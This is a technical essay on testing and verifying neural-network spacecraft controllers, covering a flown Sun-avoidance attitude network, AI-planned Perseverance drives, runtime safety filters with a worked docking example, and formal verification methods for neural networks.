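The ten processor tests revealed both faults that Hobbs and colleagues describe. One was an error in calculating the pointing commands. The other was that the network sent new commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The team had corrected neither fault after thousands of runs in the simple simulation. This supports the central claim of staged testing, that a few tests under new conditions can be worth more than many repetitions under old ones. It also suggests that a team that skips a stage may launch a spacecraft with faults that the stage would have revealed.

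In flight, the network kept the Sun outside the 45-degree limit. The satellite's simulated attitude usually stayed within 5 degrees of its attitude in flight, and the largest differences appeared while the satellite settled after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the comparison supports. The team made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. This is a fair way to check a simulator, because even a perfect one would disagree with the flight if it started from the wrong conditions. But nobody had those conditions when the team had to decide whether the network was ready to fly. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that exact predictions are nearly impossible before a flight, and that preflight tests mainly provide trends and expected limits. To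 check those limits, engineers would need flights from many different starting conditions.

A difference of 5 degrees could also matter near a limit. If the sensor comes within 48 degrees of the Sun in a simulation, the true angle in flight might be 43 degrees, which breaks the rule. Engineers can allow for this with a safety margin, and the network had one, but they still have to know how large the difference can get in the situations that matter. It was largest after big turns, which the satellite makes to avoid the Sun.

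The mission required the sensor to stay within 30 degrees of its assigned direction. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite stopped meeting this requirement because it was turning away from the Sun. The network's designers intended Sun avoidance to come first, and that was the right priority. But the two requirements conflict only when the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the assigned direction. Otherwise, the satellite can point 30 degrees to the far side of that direction and stay at least the required 45 degrees from the Sun. A controller that gives up its target when the Sun is more than 15 degrees from it is safe but more cautious than it needs to be.

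The scenario was also narrow. The network controlled only the satellite's orientation, which Hobbs and colleagues consider easier to train for and safer to test than movement through space. They had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults in the hardware tests, or measured the forces that the actuators produced. The flight is therefore good evidence that this network can do this task with healthy equipment, but little evidence about how it would handle a failed reaction wheel or how a network would steer one spacecraft towards another.

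### Other flights in 2025

In November 2025, the University of Würzburg announced an experiment that it described as the first time AI had controlled a satellite's attitude in orbit. Because the network commanded the actuators directly, the flight was probably a harder test of the gap between simulation and reality than the flight with the Sun rule. If a real reaction wheel responds more slowly than the simulated one, a network that controls the wheel has to correct the difference itself, whereas ordinary control software can correct much of it for a network that only chooses directions.

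In December 2025, Perseverance made two drives along routes planned by a generative AI model. The team used Anthropic's Claude to choose waypoints from the same images and data that human planners use (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*). The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). The model had identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples in orbital images and used data on the slope of the ground.

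Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Geo News' *NASA's perseverance rover completed first-ever AI-planned drive on Mars* reports that the tests led to one minor adjustment.

These drives were a smaller step in onboard autonomy than they might seem, because the model ran on Earth and produced fixed routes that engineers could inspect and simulate before the rover moved. The engineers only needed to know whether these two routes were safe, not how the model would behave on every possible landscape. Perseverance was still following commands from Earth, although it used its own software to drive between the waypoints. The demonstration shows that an unverified AI model can still do useful work if people have time to test each result, which they don't when a spacecraft has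 to act within seconds.

### When the software keeps changing

Staged testing works best when the team flies the same software it tested. The network in the case study was trained only on the ground, and its weights stayed fixed in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues expect engineers to later retrain such networks on the ground with new flight data and send up periodic updates. Each update could go through the stages again, but the team would have to decide how many tests to repeat. The Remote Agent's change board faced the same choice when it chose a known bug over a fix that had too little testing.

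Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers have not yet established concrete verification steps for these later phases, and they call for more standard ways of testing. Perseverance offers one workable pattern, because its team tested the second set of capabilities while the first was already in use on Mars. But its engineers knew which capabilities they were adding, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the update's purpose. A team that retrains a network may therefore have to repeat tests that the old version passed.

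A network that keeps learning in orbit would be even harder to test, because its behaviour could change after ground testing ends. Engineers on Earth might not have time to check a new version before it takes control. Hobbs and colleagues expect the safety of such a spacecraft to depend heavily on onboard monitors.

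## The case for runtime checks around an unproven controller

Runtime assurance, which puts an onboard monitor between the controller and the spacecraft, can work even if nobody can predict what the controller will do. Engineers still have to prove that the monitor and the response it triggers work, but both can be much simpler than the controller because they only have to keep the spacecraft safe.

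In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that this proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. A proof about a separate monitor would still hold after the kind of late bug fix that worried the change board on Deep Space 1. A monitor that limited how long the ion engine could run might also have stopped the engine after the deadlock, whatever the cause.

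Runtime assurance could also narrow the "trust gap" that keeps autonomy software from flying. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues note that a monitor can correct a controller that gets close to a limit during a flight test, so the test can continue and produce more data.

The best operational evidence comes from aircraft. Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used a model of the aircraft and the terrain and did not need to model the pilot.

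### A speed limit for docking

Suppose a spacecraft is 50 metres from a target it is going to dock with, and its thrusters can slow it by at most 0.01 m/s². At speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 0.01) metres to stop. To be able to stop before it reaches the target, it must keep to this limit:

v ≤ √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1.0 m/s.

This example leaves out the gentle contact that ends a real docking. If the range measurement could be wrong by 5 metres, the target may be only 45 metres away, and the speed limit falls to √(2 × 0.01 × 45), or about 0.95 m/s.

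A monitor that only checked whether the two craft had touched would be useless. At 2 m/s, the spacecraft would need 200 metres to stop, so a collision would be certain long before it happened. The monitor has to keep the spacecraft inside a *safe set*, a set of states from which it can always avoid breaking the rule. For a measured distance d and maximum braking a, the margin is

h = d − 5 − v²/(2a),

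and the safe set contains every state with h ≥ 0. At 50 metres and 0.90 m/s, the stopping distance is 40.5 metres, so the margin is 4.5 metres. Now suppose a neural network is steering and keeps commanding full forward thrust, which would add 0.01 m/s every second.

### Switching to a trusted backup

The switching design, also called the Simplex architecture, has a monitor, a decision rule and a trusted backup controller. In this example, the backup brakes as hard as it can. Once a second, the monitor calculates where the network's command would leave the spacecraft a second later. If the margin would still be at least zero, the decision rule lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

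Each second of full thrust at this speed reduces the margin by about 1.8 metres, because the spacecraft gets closer and also needs more room to stop. The margin falls from 4.5 metres to 2.7, then to 0.9. Another second of thrust would make it negative, so the decision rule switches to full braking. From then on the margin stays at 0.9 metres, because every metre the spacecraft travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre.

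The designers also have to decide when to return control to the network. One option is to do so as soon as the network's command is safe again. Here that happens after 50 seconds of braking, when the speed has fallen to 0.42 m/s. One second of thrust then uses up almost all the margin, and the backup takes over again. Frequent switching of this kind can wear out thrusters and other actuators. The alternative is to leave the backup in control until, for instance, the spacecraft has stopped or an operator has given permission.

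### Changing the command as little as possible

The filtering design doesn't have to choose between the network's command and full braking. It calculates the safe command closest to the one the network gave:

choose u to minimise (u − u_network)², subject to a safety condition.

The safety condition usually comes from a *control barrier function*, which assigns a number to every state. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside, like the margin h. The condition is

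rate of change of h ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls as it gets smaller. When the margin reaches zero it may not shrink at all, so it can never become negative.

In the docking example, the rate of change of h is −v(1 + u/a), where u is the forward acceleration. With k = 0.2 per second, the condition becomes

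u ≤ a × (0.2h/v − 1).

With a margin of 4.5 metres and a speed of 0.90 m/s, the right-hand side is zero. The filter therefore turns the command for full thrust into coasting, and then brakes harder as the margin shrinks:

| Time | Network's command (m/s²) | After switching (m/s²) | After filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +0.010 | +0.010 | 0 |
| 1 s | +0.010 | +0.010 | −0.002 |
| 2 s | +0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
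| 10 s | +0.010 | −0.010 | −0.009 |

The filter steps in earlier but more gently. A larger k would make it wait longer and then brake more abruptly.

Both designs prevent a collision, but neither docks the spacecraft. If the range error stays at 5 metres, the filter stops the spacecraft at a measured distance of about 5 metres from the target. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, address a similar problem, in which a filter that assumes the worst disturbance keeps the spacecraft out of part of the safe set even when conditions are good. Their controller allows for this and guarantees both safety and docking within set tolerances. They tested it in simulation.

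A filter can enforce several constraints at once only if it has access to low-level commands such as thrust. Hobbs and colleagues flew the Sun rule with a network that issued pointing directions instead. At that level, they say, engineers can only switch to a backup or adjust the requested direction, and these methods tend to intervene more often than necessary.

### Filters on simulated spacecraft

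In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026), Yang and Ben-Larbi of the University of Würzburg trained a network to turn a simulated spacecraft while keeping an instrument out of a cone around a forbidden direction. They tested whether it could learn to do this without a filter. The network lost 10 points for each tenth of a second inside the cone and earned 9 or 10 for each tenth on target. With this scoring, a shortcut through the cone could still raise the total score if it got the instrument on target soon enough. In their simulations, the penalty alone could not guarantee that the instrument stayed out of the cone, but adding a barrier filter could.

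In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) simulated a spacecraft that flies around a target, stays outside a 10-metre keep-out zone, and then approaches through a narrow cone. Their first controller solved an optimisation problem before each command. It flew well, but it sometimes took 125 milliseconds to compute a command on a PC, and commands were due every 100 milliseconds, so they trained a neural network to imitate it.

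A network trained only by imitation left the approach cone. The full version, trained with barrier conditions and run with a filter, stayed within the limits. It took 28.1 milliseconds on average on a commercial microcontroller, and 32.8 at most. The team also put the filter around a simple controller without information about the forbidden zones. That controller stayed safe too, but the filter had to intervene constantly and the thruster commands became jerky. A filter therefore works best around a controller that already stays within most of the limits.

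The filter can also be a secondary safeguard. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes a rendezvous system in which the planning software provides the main safety guarantees and the barrier filter is an optional last layer.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests on an F-16 in which a barrier filter kept a human pilot within limits on acceleration, altitude and location. For spacecraft, these studies offer simulations and a timing test on one chip. Hobbs and colleagues flew a safety filter, which they call a guardrail, in orbit, but they leave its full analysis to later work, so the flight provides little evidence of how well it performed.

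### What engineers still have to prove

A safe command must exist in every state of the safe set. In the docking example, the proof of this is short because full braking never reduces the margin. But the proof assumes that the thrusters deliver their full 0.01 m/s². If one of two thrusters fails and the braking force halves, a spacecraft moving at 0.92 m/s needs 85 metres to stop but has at most 50. For the spacecraft to survive that failure, engineers would have to set the speed limit at about 0.67 m/s, which would slow every docking.

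Meinert and colleagues encountered this problem in a version of the optimising controller that restricted only the spacecraft's position. This version could reach a point where no command satisfied both the keep-out rule and the thruster limits. Their barrier function avoided this by including the stopping distance, as the margin h does.

Safety rules can also conflict when each allows a safe command but no single command satisfies them all. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues gives the example of an aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One system deals with the more critical danger first, even if the aircraft then breaks the other rule. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses separate filters for the movement, orientation and robot arm of a spacecraft that grasps a tumbling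 target. Each later filter takes the earlier filters' commands into account. The approach worked in simulation, but designers would still have to show that the earlier commands always leave the later filters a safe command.

The monitor's own code also has to be correct. The faulty daemon in the Remote Agent's executive was a small monitor of this kind, so simplicity alone does not guarantee correctness. Still, model checking and theorem proving suit a small monitor much better than a large planner or network. The monitor must also keep running if the controller fails, which is hard to guarantee if the two share a processor or wait for each other's signals.

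The spacecraft keeps moving while the monitor calculates. In the docking example, starting to brake one second late reduces the margin by up to 1.8 metres. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) examines such delays in a simulated spacecraft approach. The paper's filter adds a margin for the delay and starts a new calculation only when one of two internal signals reaches a threshold. A conventional filter recalculates at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed.

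Timing becomes harder if the barrier function is a neural network. Engineers may train one when they can't find a formula for the safe set. They must then check that it is positive or zero at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and consistent with the barrier condition everywhere in between. A grid of states soon becomes too large to check, just as a grid of test inputs does.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check the function during the flight, and only for states the spacecraft could reach soon. They find those states by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can enter within a given time. If the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the spacecraft needs 10 seconds to get to safety, each check must cover the next 10.2 seconds and finish in under 0.1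 seconds. Covering a longer period includes more states, so the check may take longer and raise more false warnings.

Finally, the monitor needs accurate information about the spacecraft's state. If the range error in the docking example is 8 metres instead of the assumed 5, a spacecraft that starts braking at its speed limit will hit the target at about 0.24 m/s, even though the mathematics is correct.

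*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two safeguards for a neural network that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Filtering the network's commands did not measurably improve safety. Correcting the positions it received, assuming the worst possible error, cut near-collisions by 90%. Both methods used the same worst-case estimate. The paper's explanation is that the network had learned to avoid conflicts over several steps, and a filter that checked one step ahead disrupted those manoeuvres.

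In the docking example, this would mean subtracting 5 metres from the measured range before the network receives it. This correction might also help a spacecraft, but it gives no guarantee, because the network could still respond badly to the corrected range. A designer could both correct the range and filter the command.

Needless interventions are a problem too. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. On a spacecraft, a false alarm during docking could waste fuel and a rare opportunity to dock.

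### Watchdogs that predict trouble

A guardrail enforces a stated rule, such as a speed limit, while a statistical watchdog estimates how well the controller is likely to perform and warns when the estimate falls. Hobbs and colleagues built a watchdog called BetterNet for the network they flew. They used simulations to learn how activity patterns inside the network relate to its chance of both pointing at its target and avoiding the Sun. BetterNet also scores how much the current situation differs from those simulations.

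On data from the flight, BetterNet's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That could be enough warning to postpone an observation or switch to another controller.

This result is encouraging, but one event in one flight can't show how often BetterNet would miss a problem or give a false alarm. It was probably also an easy case, because a simple calculation of the Sun's position might have predicted the turn away from the target. The flight closely resembled the simulations, so it didn't test whether BetterNet can recognise an unfamiliar situation.

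A watchdog can warn of problems that no rule covers, but it guarantees nothing. If it wrongly predicts good performance in the docking example, only the guardrail will stop the spacecraft from going too fast.

### When stopping isn't safe

Runtime assurance works best when the spacecraft can always retreat to a safe state. In a rendezvous, it can hold position directly ahead of or behind its target on the same circular orbit, or circle the target at a safe distance. Neither needs thrust in the standard simplified model of orbital motion. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes a simulated 50-kilogram spacecraft that had to stay at least 500 metres from another. When its controller's command would have broken that rule, a backup steered it towards one of these safe paths.

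A lander has no safe state to wait in until it is on the ground. Lunar gravity is about 1.6 m/s², so hovering for a minute takes as much fuel as changing speed by almost 100 m/s. Early in the descent, the lander may be able to return to orbit. Later it won't have enough fuel, so the backup controller has to be able to land it.

Engineers could still use a design that switches from an unproven controller to a proven backup. Suppose a neural network steers a lander toward the smoothest site in its camera images, while a simpler, proven program can land at a site chosen before launch. A monitor would pass on the network's commands only while the lander had enough fuel for the backup to reach its own site. But if the network's site is far away, the lander can't get there without passing the point where the backup runs out of reach of its own. At that point, the monitor must either switch to the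 backup and give up the smoother site or let the unproven network finish the landing.

Orbit insertion raises a similar difficulty, because the backup has to complete the burn. The backup could be a fixed sequence prepared on the ground, and the monitor would have to ensure that enough time and fuel always remained to run it. If engineers trust that sequence, though, they may not need the network. The tutorial advises against runtime assurance when a simple controller can meet the requirements, because the extra parts add cost and can fail. The network would have to offer something the fixed sequence can't, such as a better orbit after a partial engine failure, but the backup might not work after such a failure.

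*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup controller's plans while it is running, so engineers have less to prove about the backup before launch. For a lander, this would mean always keeping a complete, checked plan that ends on the ground. The monitor would accept a new command only if the backup could produce another safe plan from the resulting state. If not, the lander would follow the last plan that passed. The backup could then be an unproven planner or even a neural network.

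The check still needs a proof and an accurate model. Errors in a prediction tend to grow with its length, and a plan for a whole descent is much longer than a plan to stop. A gust of wind on Mars or an unseen boulder could make a checked plan unsafe. Even with runtime assurance, engineers need strong evidence before launch that the backup or the onboard check can complete the descent safely despite such events.

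### Controllers that keep learning

The case for a separate monitor is strongest when a network keeps learning in flight, since its ground tests then go out of date. The docking limit depends only on the thrusters and the range error, so it stays at 0.95 m/s at 50 metres whatever the network learns. The proof remains valid as long as the learning can't change the monitor, the backup or the safe set.

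The monitor protects the spacecraft from collisions but does not keep the network useful. If learning made the network too aggressive, the monitor might cut short one approach after another until the fuel ran out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime checks for vehicles mostly cover immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle enough resources to complete the mission. On a spacecraft, such a check could reject a collision-free approach that would use the fuel needed to get home.

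A watchdog may not remain reliable as the network learns. BetterNet relies on patterns inside a network with fixed weights, and learning changes the weights, so a pattern's meaning may change. Engineers would probably have to refit the watchdog after each substantial change, using simulations of the new network, which would exist only on the spacecraft. The new weights could be sent to Earth, but until the updated watchdog arrived, the spacecraft would have to keep using the old network or fly the new one without a reliable warning system.

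## Can a neural-network controller be proved safe?

Runtime monitors would matter less if engineers could prove before launch that a network controls its spacecraft safely. Hobbs and colleagues consider this impractical for complex spacecraft control, because formal methods for neural networks still work only for small state spaces and short time horizons. Results up to September 2026 mostly support this view for a whole spacecraft, but it is too pessimistic for a network on its own. There are also now ways around the limit on time horizons, at least for simple problems.

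### What a verifier asks about a network

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to answer one kind of question: for every input in a given region, does the output stay within given bounds? In symbols, it tries to prove that

F(x) > 0 for every x in B,

where x is the list of inputs, B is the region, and F(x) is the margin by which the output meets the rule. For the Sun rule, B might contain every situation in which the Sun is 45 to 60 degrees from the instrument. F could then be the angle between the Sun and the direction the network chooses, minus 45 degrees. The verifier either proves the statement, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without an answer.

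Many networks consist mainly of units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Take a tiny network with two of them, an input x between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The simplest way to bound y is to work out a range for each unit separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the method doesn't account for the units sharing the same x, which means they can never both equal 1.

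Splitting on the sign of x gives a better answer. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves that y never exceeds 1.

A larger network has many undecided units, whose inputs could be either positive or negative, and splitting on each one can double the number of cases. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases, and 20 can give over a million. Two layers of 64 units would give about 3 × 10^38 if every unit were undecided. In practice, many units are decided in most regions, and a verifier can often settle a case without splitting further.

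*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that tries straight-line bounds first. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The verifier adds the two bounds, which cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting.

The lines don't fit exactly. At x = 0 the first line allows an output of 0.5, although the unit gives 0, and in a large network such gaps add up. If the final bound is too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the region into smaller boxes, where the lines fit better, and repeats the process on any it hasn't settled. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. But halving the range of every input produces 16 boxes for 4 inputs, 4,096 for 12 and over a billion for 30, so the number of inputs can matter as much as the size of the network.

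### A network can pass and the aircraft still collide

The pointing controller described earlier, whose corrections were 2.5 times too large, would pass a query that checks whether it always turns the spacecraft towards its target. Its fault appears only when the controller runs repeatedly and each command changes the next input.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early prototype stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained a set of small neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. These networks became a standard test for verifiers. Most of this work checked single decisions, such as whether a network could ever give an all-clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and closing.

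Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters instead. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each instruction at once, and an intruder that flew straight, they found starting positions from which the two aircraft collided. Years of proofs about the separate networks had not ruled this out, because none concerned the distance between the aircraft over time. The finding applied to the compressed prototype, so it doesn't show that later versions of the system were unsafe.

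Closed-loop verification has since produced its own tools and shared test problems, several of them about spacecraft.

### How overestimates grow around the loop

Reachability analysis extends the check from one decision to a whole run. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a set of possible states, such as every position within a metre of the planned one. The tool calculates the range of commands the network could give from that set, then uses the equations of motion to find everywhere those commands could take the spacecraft before the next command. The next step starts from the resulting set. If no set along the way includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the whole run.

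For most systems, nobody can compute these sets exactly, so the tool makes each one a little too large, which keeps the proof valid. But the next step starts from the enlarged set, and the excess can grow until the set includes unsafe states that the spacecraft would never reach. When that happens, the tool can't determine whether the controller is safe.

A simple example shows how bad this can get. Suppose a network corrects half of the pointing error at every step:

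next error = error + command, where command = −0.5 × error.

If the error starts between −1 and 1 degree, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to include the case of a 1-degree error with a command of +0.5 degrees, even though the network would never give that command for that error. Its upper bound on the next error is therefore 1.5 degrees.

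| Step | Largest possible error | Bound from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1° | 1° |
| 1 | 0.5° | 1.5° |
| 2 | 0.25° | 2.25° |
| 5 | 0.03° | 7.6° |
| 10 | 0.001° | 58° |

The controller settles on its target, while the analysis makes it look as if it is spinning away.

The remedy is to keep the command as a function of the error. A tool might show that the command equals −0.5 times the error, to within 0.01 degrees. The next error is then half the last one, to within 0.01 degrees, and after ten steps the bound on the error is about 0.02 degrees. POLAR-Express does this with polynomials and a small allowance for the remainder.

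Tracking how later states depend on earlier ones can make verification much faster. Wang and colleagues tested several tools on a network that keeps a simulated quadrotor close to a moving reference point for 30 steps, or six seconds. POLAR-Express, which tracks these dependencies, proved the network safe in 13 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which also tracks them, needed 16 minutes. A third method combined α,β-CROWN with a separate tool for the quadrotor's motion and passed only ranges of values between the two. It had produced no result after three hours.

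Rotation causes a second kind of excess, called the wrapping effect. If a tool stores its sets as boxes aligned with the axes, a square turned by 45 degrees needs a box about 1.4 times as wide. Each later turn starts from the enlarged box, so after eight turns the box is 16 times as wide as the real square, which is back where it started. This matters for spacecraft because their attitude and relative orbits both involve rotation.

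Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the build-up on a simulated rover with an obstacle in its path. They compared their method, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV 2.0, an established tool that in this test enclosed its result in a box at every step. Each tool calculated the positions and headings from which the rover might hit the obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for the last half-second before impact, and 3.2 times as large for the last 2.5 seconds. The researchers were testing their own tool on a single small problem, but the result fits what the theory predicts.

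The tools can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues found that on one quadrotor problem, the sets computed by another tool, CORA, did not contain paths that a simulation had followed. An engineer who relied on those sets could have accepted a false statement as proved.

### What researchers have proved about docking

Docking is the spacecraft problem researchers have studied most in this way. The usual version has two craft moving in a plane, with a state of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. In Wang and colleagues' test, the approaching craft starts about 35 metres away and must stay under a speed limit, about 0.27 m/s at that distance, for 120 steps. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes the standard network for this problem, which has hidden layers of 4, 256, 256 and 4 units and issues a new command every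 second. The network has about 68,000 adjustable parameters.

A docking manoeuvre usually takes longer than two minutes, and obeying the speed limit for that long doesn't mean that the craft will ever dock. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) compares three ways to prove stronger guarantees. Reachability analysis gave no guarantee.

Using the second method, k-induction, the researchers did show that the craft always docks, but they had to train the network with the proof in mind. Ordinary induction requires some measure of progress to improve at every step. K-induction can consider several steps together, so it might be enough to show that any ten steps bring the craft at least a centimetre closer. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), a suitable measure was hard to find because the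 craft often spiralled irregularly towards its target.

The third method uses a learned certificate and established both docking and safety. A certificate is a function V that gives every state a number of zero or more. Suppose a verifier proves the following:

- V is at most 10 in every starting state.
- V is more than 10 in every unsafe state.
- From any state where V is at most 10, one step of control lowers V by at least 0.01, unless the craft has docked.

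V then starts at 10 or less and can only fall, so the craft never enters an unsafe state. V also can't fall below zero, so the craft must dock within 1,000 steps. Because the verifier checks only one step ahead, there is no chain of enlarged sets in which errors could build up. The barrier functions in runtime filters work on a similar principle, but here the engineers finish the check before launch.

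Finding V is the hard part. Researchers usually train a second network to represent it. Li and colleagues describe a common loop in which the verifier searches for a state that violates one of the conditions, the training procedure adjusts the networks to fix the violation, and the verifier checks again. If the loop never succeeds, the engineers can't tell whether the controller is unsafe or they have failed to find a suitable V.

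For the certificate work, researchers also trained networks of various sizes and simulated each one 4,000 times, with the spacecraft starting at rest up to 10 metres away in each direction. Even small networks learned to dock reliably, but none of the large ones was reliably safe. A better verifier could not have proved those networks safe, because they were sometimes unsafe. Engineers had to change the training method to produce a controller they could prove safe.

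*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes the Air Force research programme that led to the network Hobbs and colleagues flew. The programme worked with Stanford researchers to prove that a docking network always docks from anywhere in a bounded region without crashing. The report calls this proof state of the art, but adds that it shows how current methods depend on few inputs and outputs and on simple motion. That assessment is somewhat more credible because the team wanted the method to work. A model of a real docking must also include a third dimension of movement and the craft's orientation, which raises the number of state variables from 4 to at least 12.

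### When the spacecraft is unsure of its own state

In all these proofs, the network receives the true state, but a spacecraft has only an estimate of it. Lin and colleagues allow for the worst possible estimation error within a stated limit. They use α,β-CROWN to find every command the network might output at each point of a grid, for any estimate within that limit. They then calculate each point's safety margin, working backwards in time. At the final moment, the margin is the point's distance from the nearest obstacle. At each earlier moment, it is the smaller of that distance and the worst margin the rover could reach next. Any state whose margin ends up above zero is safe for all errors within the limit.

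Their main example is a rover that drives at 1 m/s through the lunar night. It tracks its position with a camera, and with its headlights off, the possible position error grows by 10 centimetres a second along each axis. Turning on the lights removes the error but uses a lot of energy. The analysis covered five seconds of driving, and the team also used it to derive an operating rule for the latest moment the rover can turn on its lights and stay safe.

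Finding the possible commands took about 30 minutes on a current graphics processor, and working backwards took another 20 seconds. The grid had 100 values for each of the three state variables and for time, or 100 million points. Two more state variables at the same resolution would multiply the number of points by 10,000, and the 30 minutes would become about seven months. One response is to train a network to represent the safe set instead of storing a grid. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) applies this to docking. The learned set is an approximation, so it needs its own check before it can serve as a proof.

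### No formula describes a docking port

Cameras make the problem much harder, partly because images are large but also because it is hard to specify which images a proof should cover. The Sun rule has an exact meaning, since the angle can be calculated from two directions. To prove that a network estimates the distance to a docking port to within 5% whenever the camera sees the port, engineers would have to define the set of images that show one. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like random noise. Nobody has a formula that includes images of the port in glaring sunlight, in half shadow or behind a smudge on the lens, and excludes all images without it.

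Researchers often prove something easier than safety. They take a real image and prove that the network's output barely changes if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. But a small camera tilt changes many pixels by much more than that, even though the scene stays the same. A pixel limit loose enough to cover the tilt would also cover images with no recognizable scene.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) describe the images through the objects in them. In a picture of a jointed arm, for example, the angles of the joints determine where each part appears. A range of angles therefore gives a range of values for every pixel, and a verifier can carry those ranges through the network to the next state. The method worked for images of up to 100 by 100 pixels on three standard simulated problems, such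 as balancing a pole on a cart. Calculating the pixel ranges took at most 26 seconds per step, and the results remained useful for several steps ahead.

This approach replaces the missing formula with a program that draws the image for each state. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing how each state produces an image, which makes it better suited to simulations than to the real world. For a docking port, the program would have to reproduce reflections from metal foil and the shadow of the approaching craft. Otherwise, the proof would not cover those effects.

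Another option is to treat the image network as a sensor and measure its errors. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They measured the errors in the network's estimates on test images from a flight simulator. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of the observed errors. With slightly wider limits, covering 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway under the original controller, but not under others with different settings.

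This approach is probably the most practical for spacecraft now, but the proof depends on a test. About one in 300 observed errors was larger than the proof allows, and real camera images may produce larger errors than simulated ones do.

### A proof and a statistical guarantee

An exact proof covers every state in a region, however unlikely, while a statistical guarantee bounds the chance of failure when states are drawn from a given probability distribution. If n independent random runs all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure in one run is about 3/n, by the same reasoning as for failure-free hours. At that confidence level, a network that stayed safe in all 4,000 docking simulations could still fail in up to about 0.075% of similar runs.

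Random runs take little computation and work with any network, even one whose internals nobody can inspect, but they may miss the failures that a proof would find. For the lunar rover, Lin and colleagues also tried 10,000 runs from each point of the grid, with random errors in the position estimate. They used the conventional planner that the network had learned to imitate, because they could analyse it exactly. The random runs missed many of the starting points from which a collision was possible, because random errors tend to cancel out, while the dangerous sequences of errors keep pushing the estimate in the same direction. More runs would hardly have helped, since the results had stopped changing after 1,000 runs per point.

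The cause of the errors determines which answer is more useful. If the errors are random from one moment to the next, the worst sequence may be too unlikely to matter, which would make the proof needlessly strict. But a misaligned camera produces errors in the same direction every time, much like the worst case.

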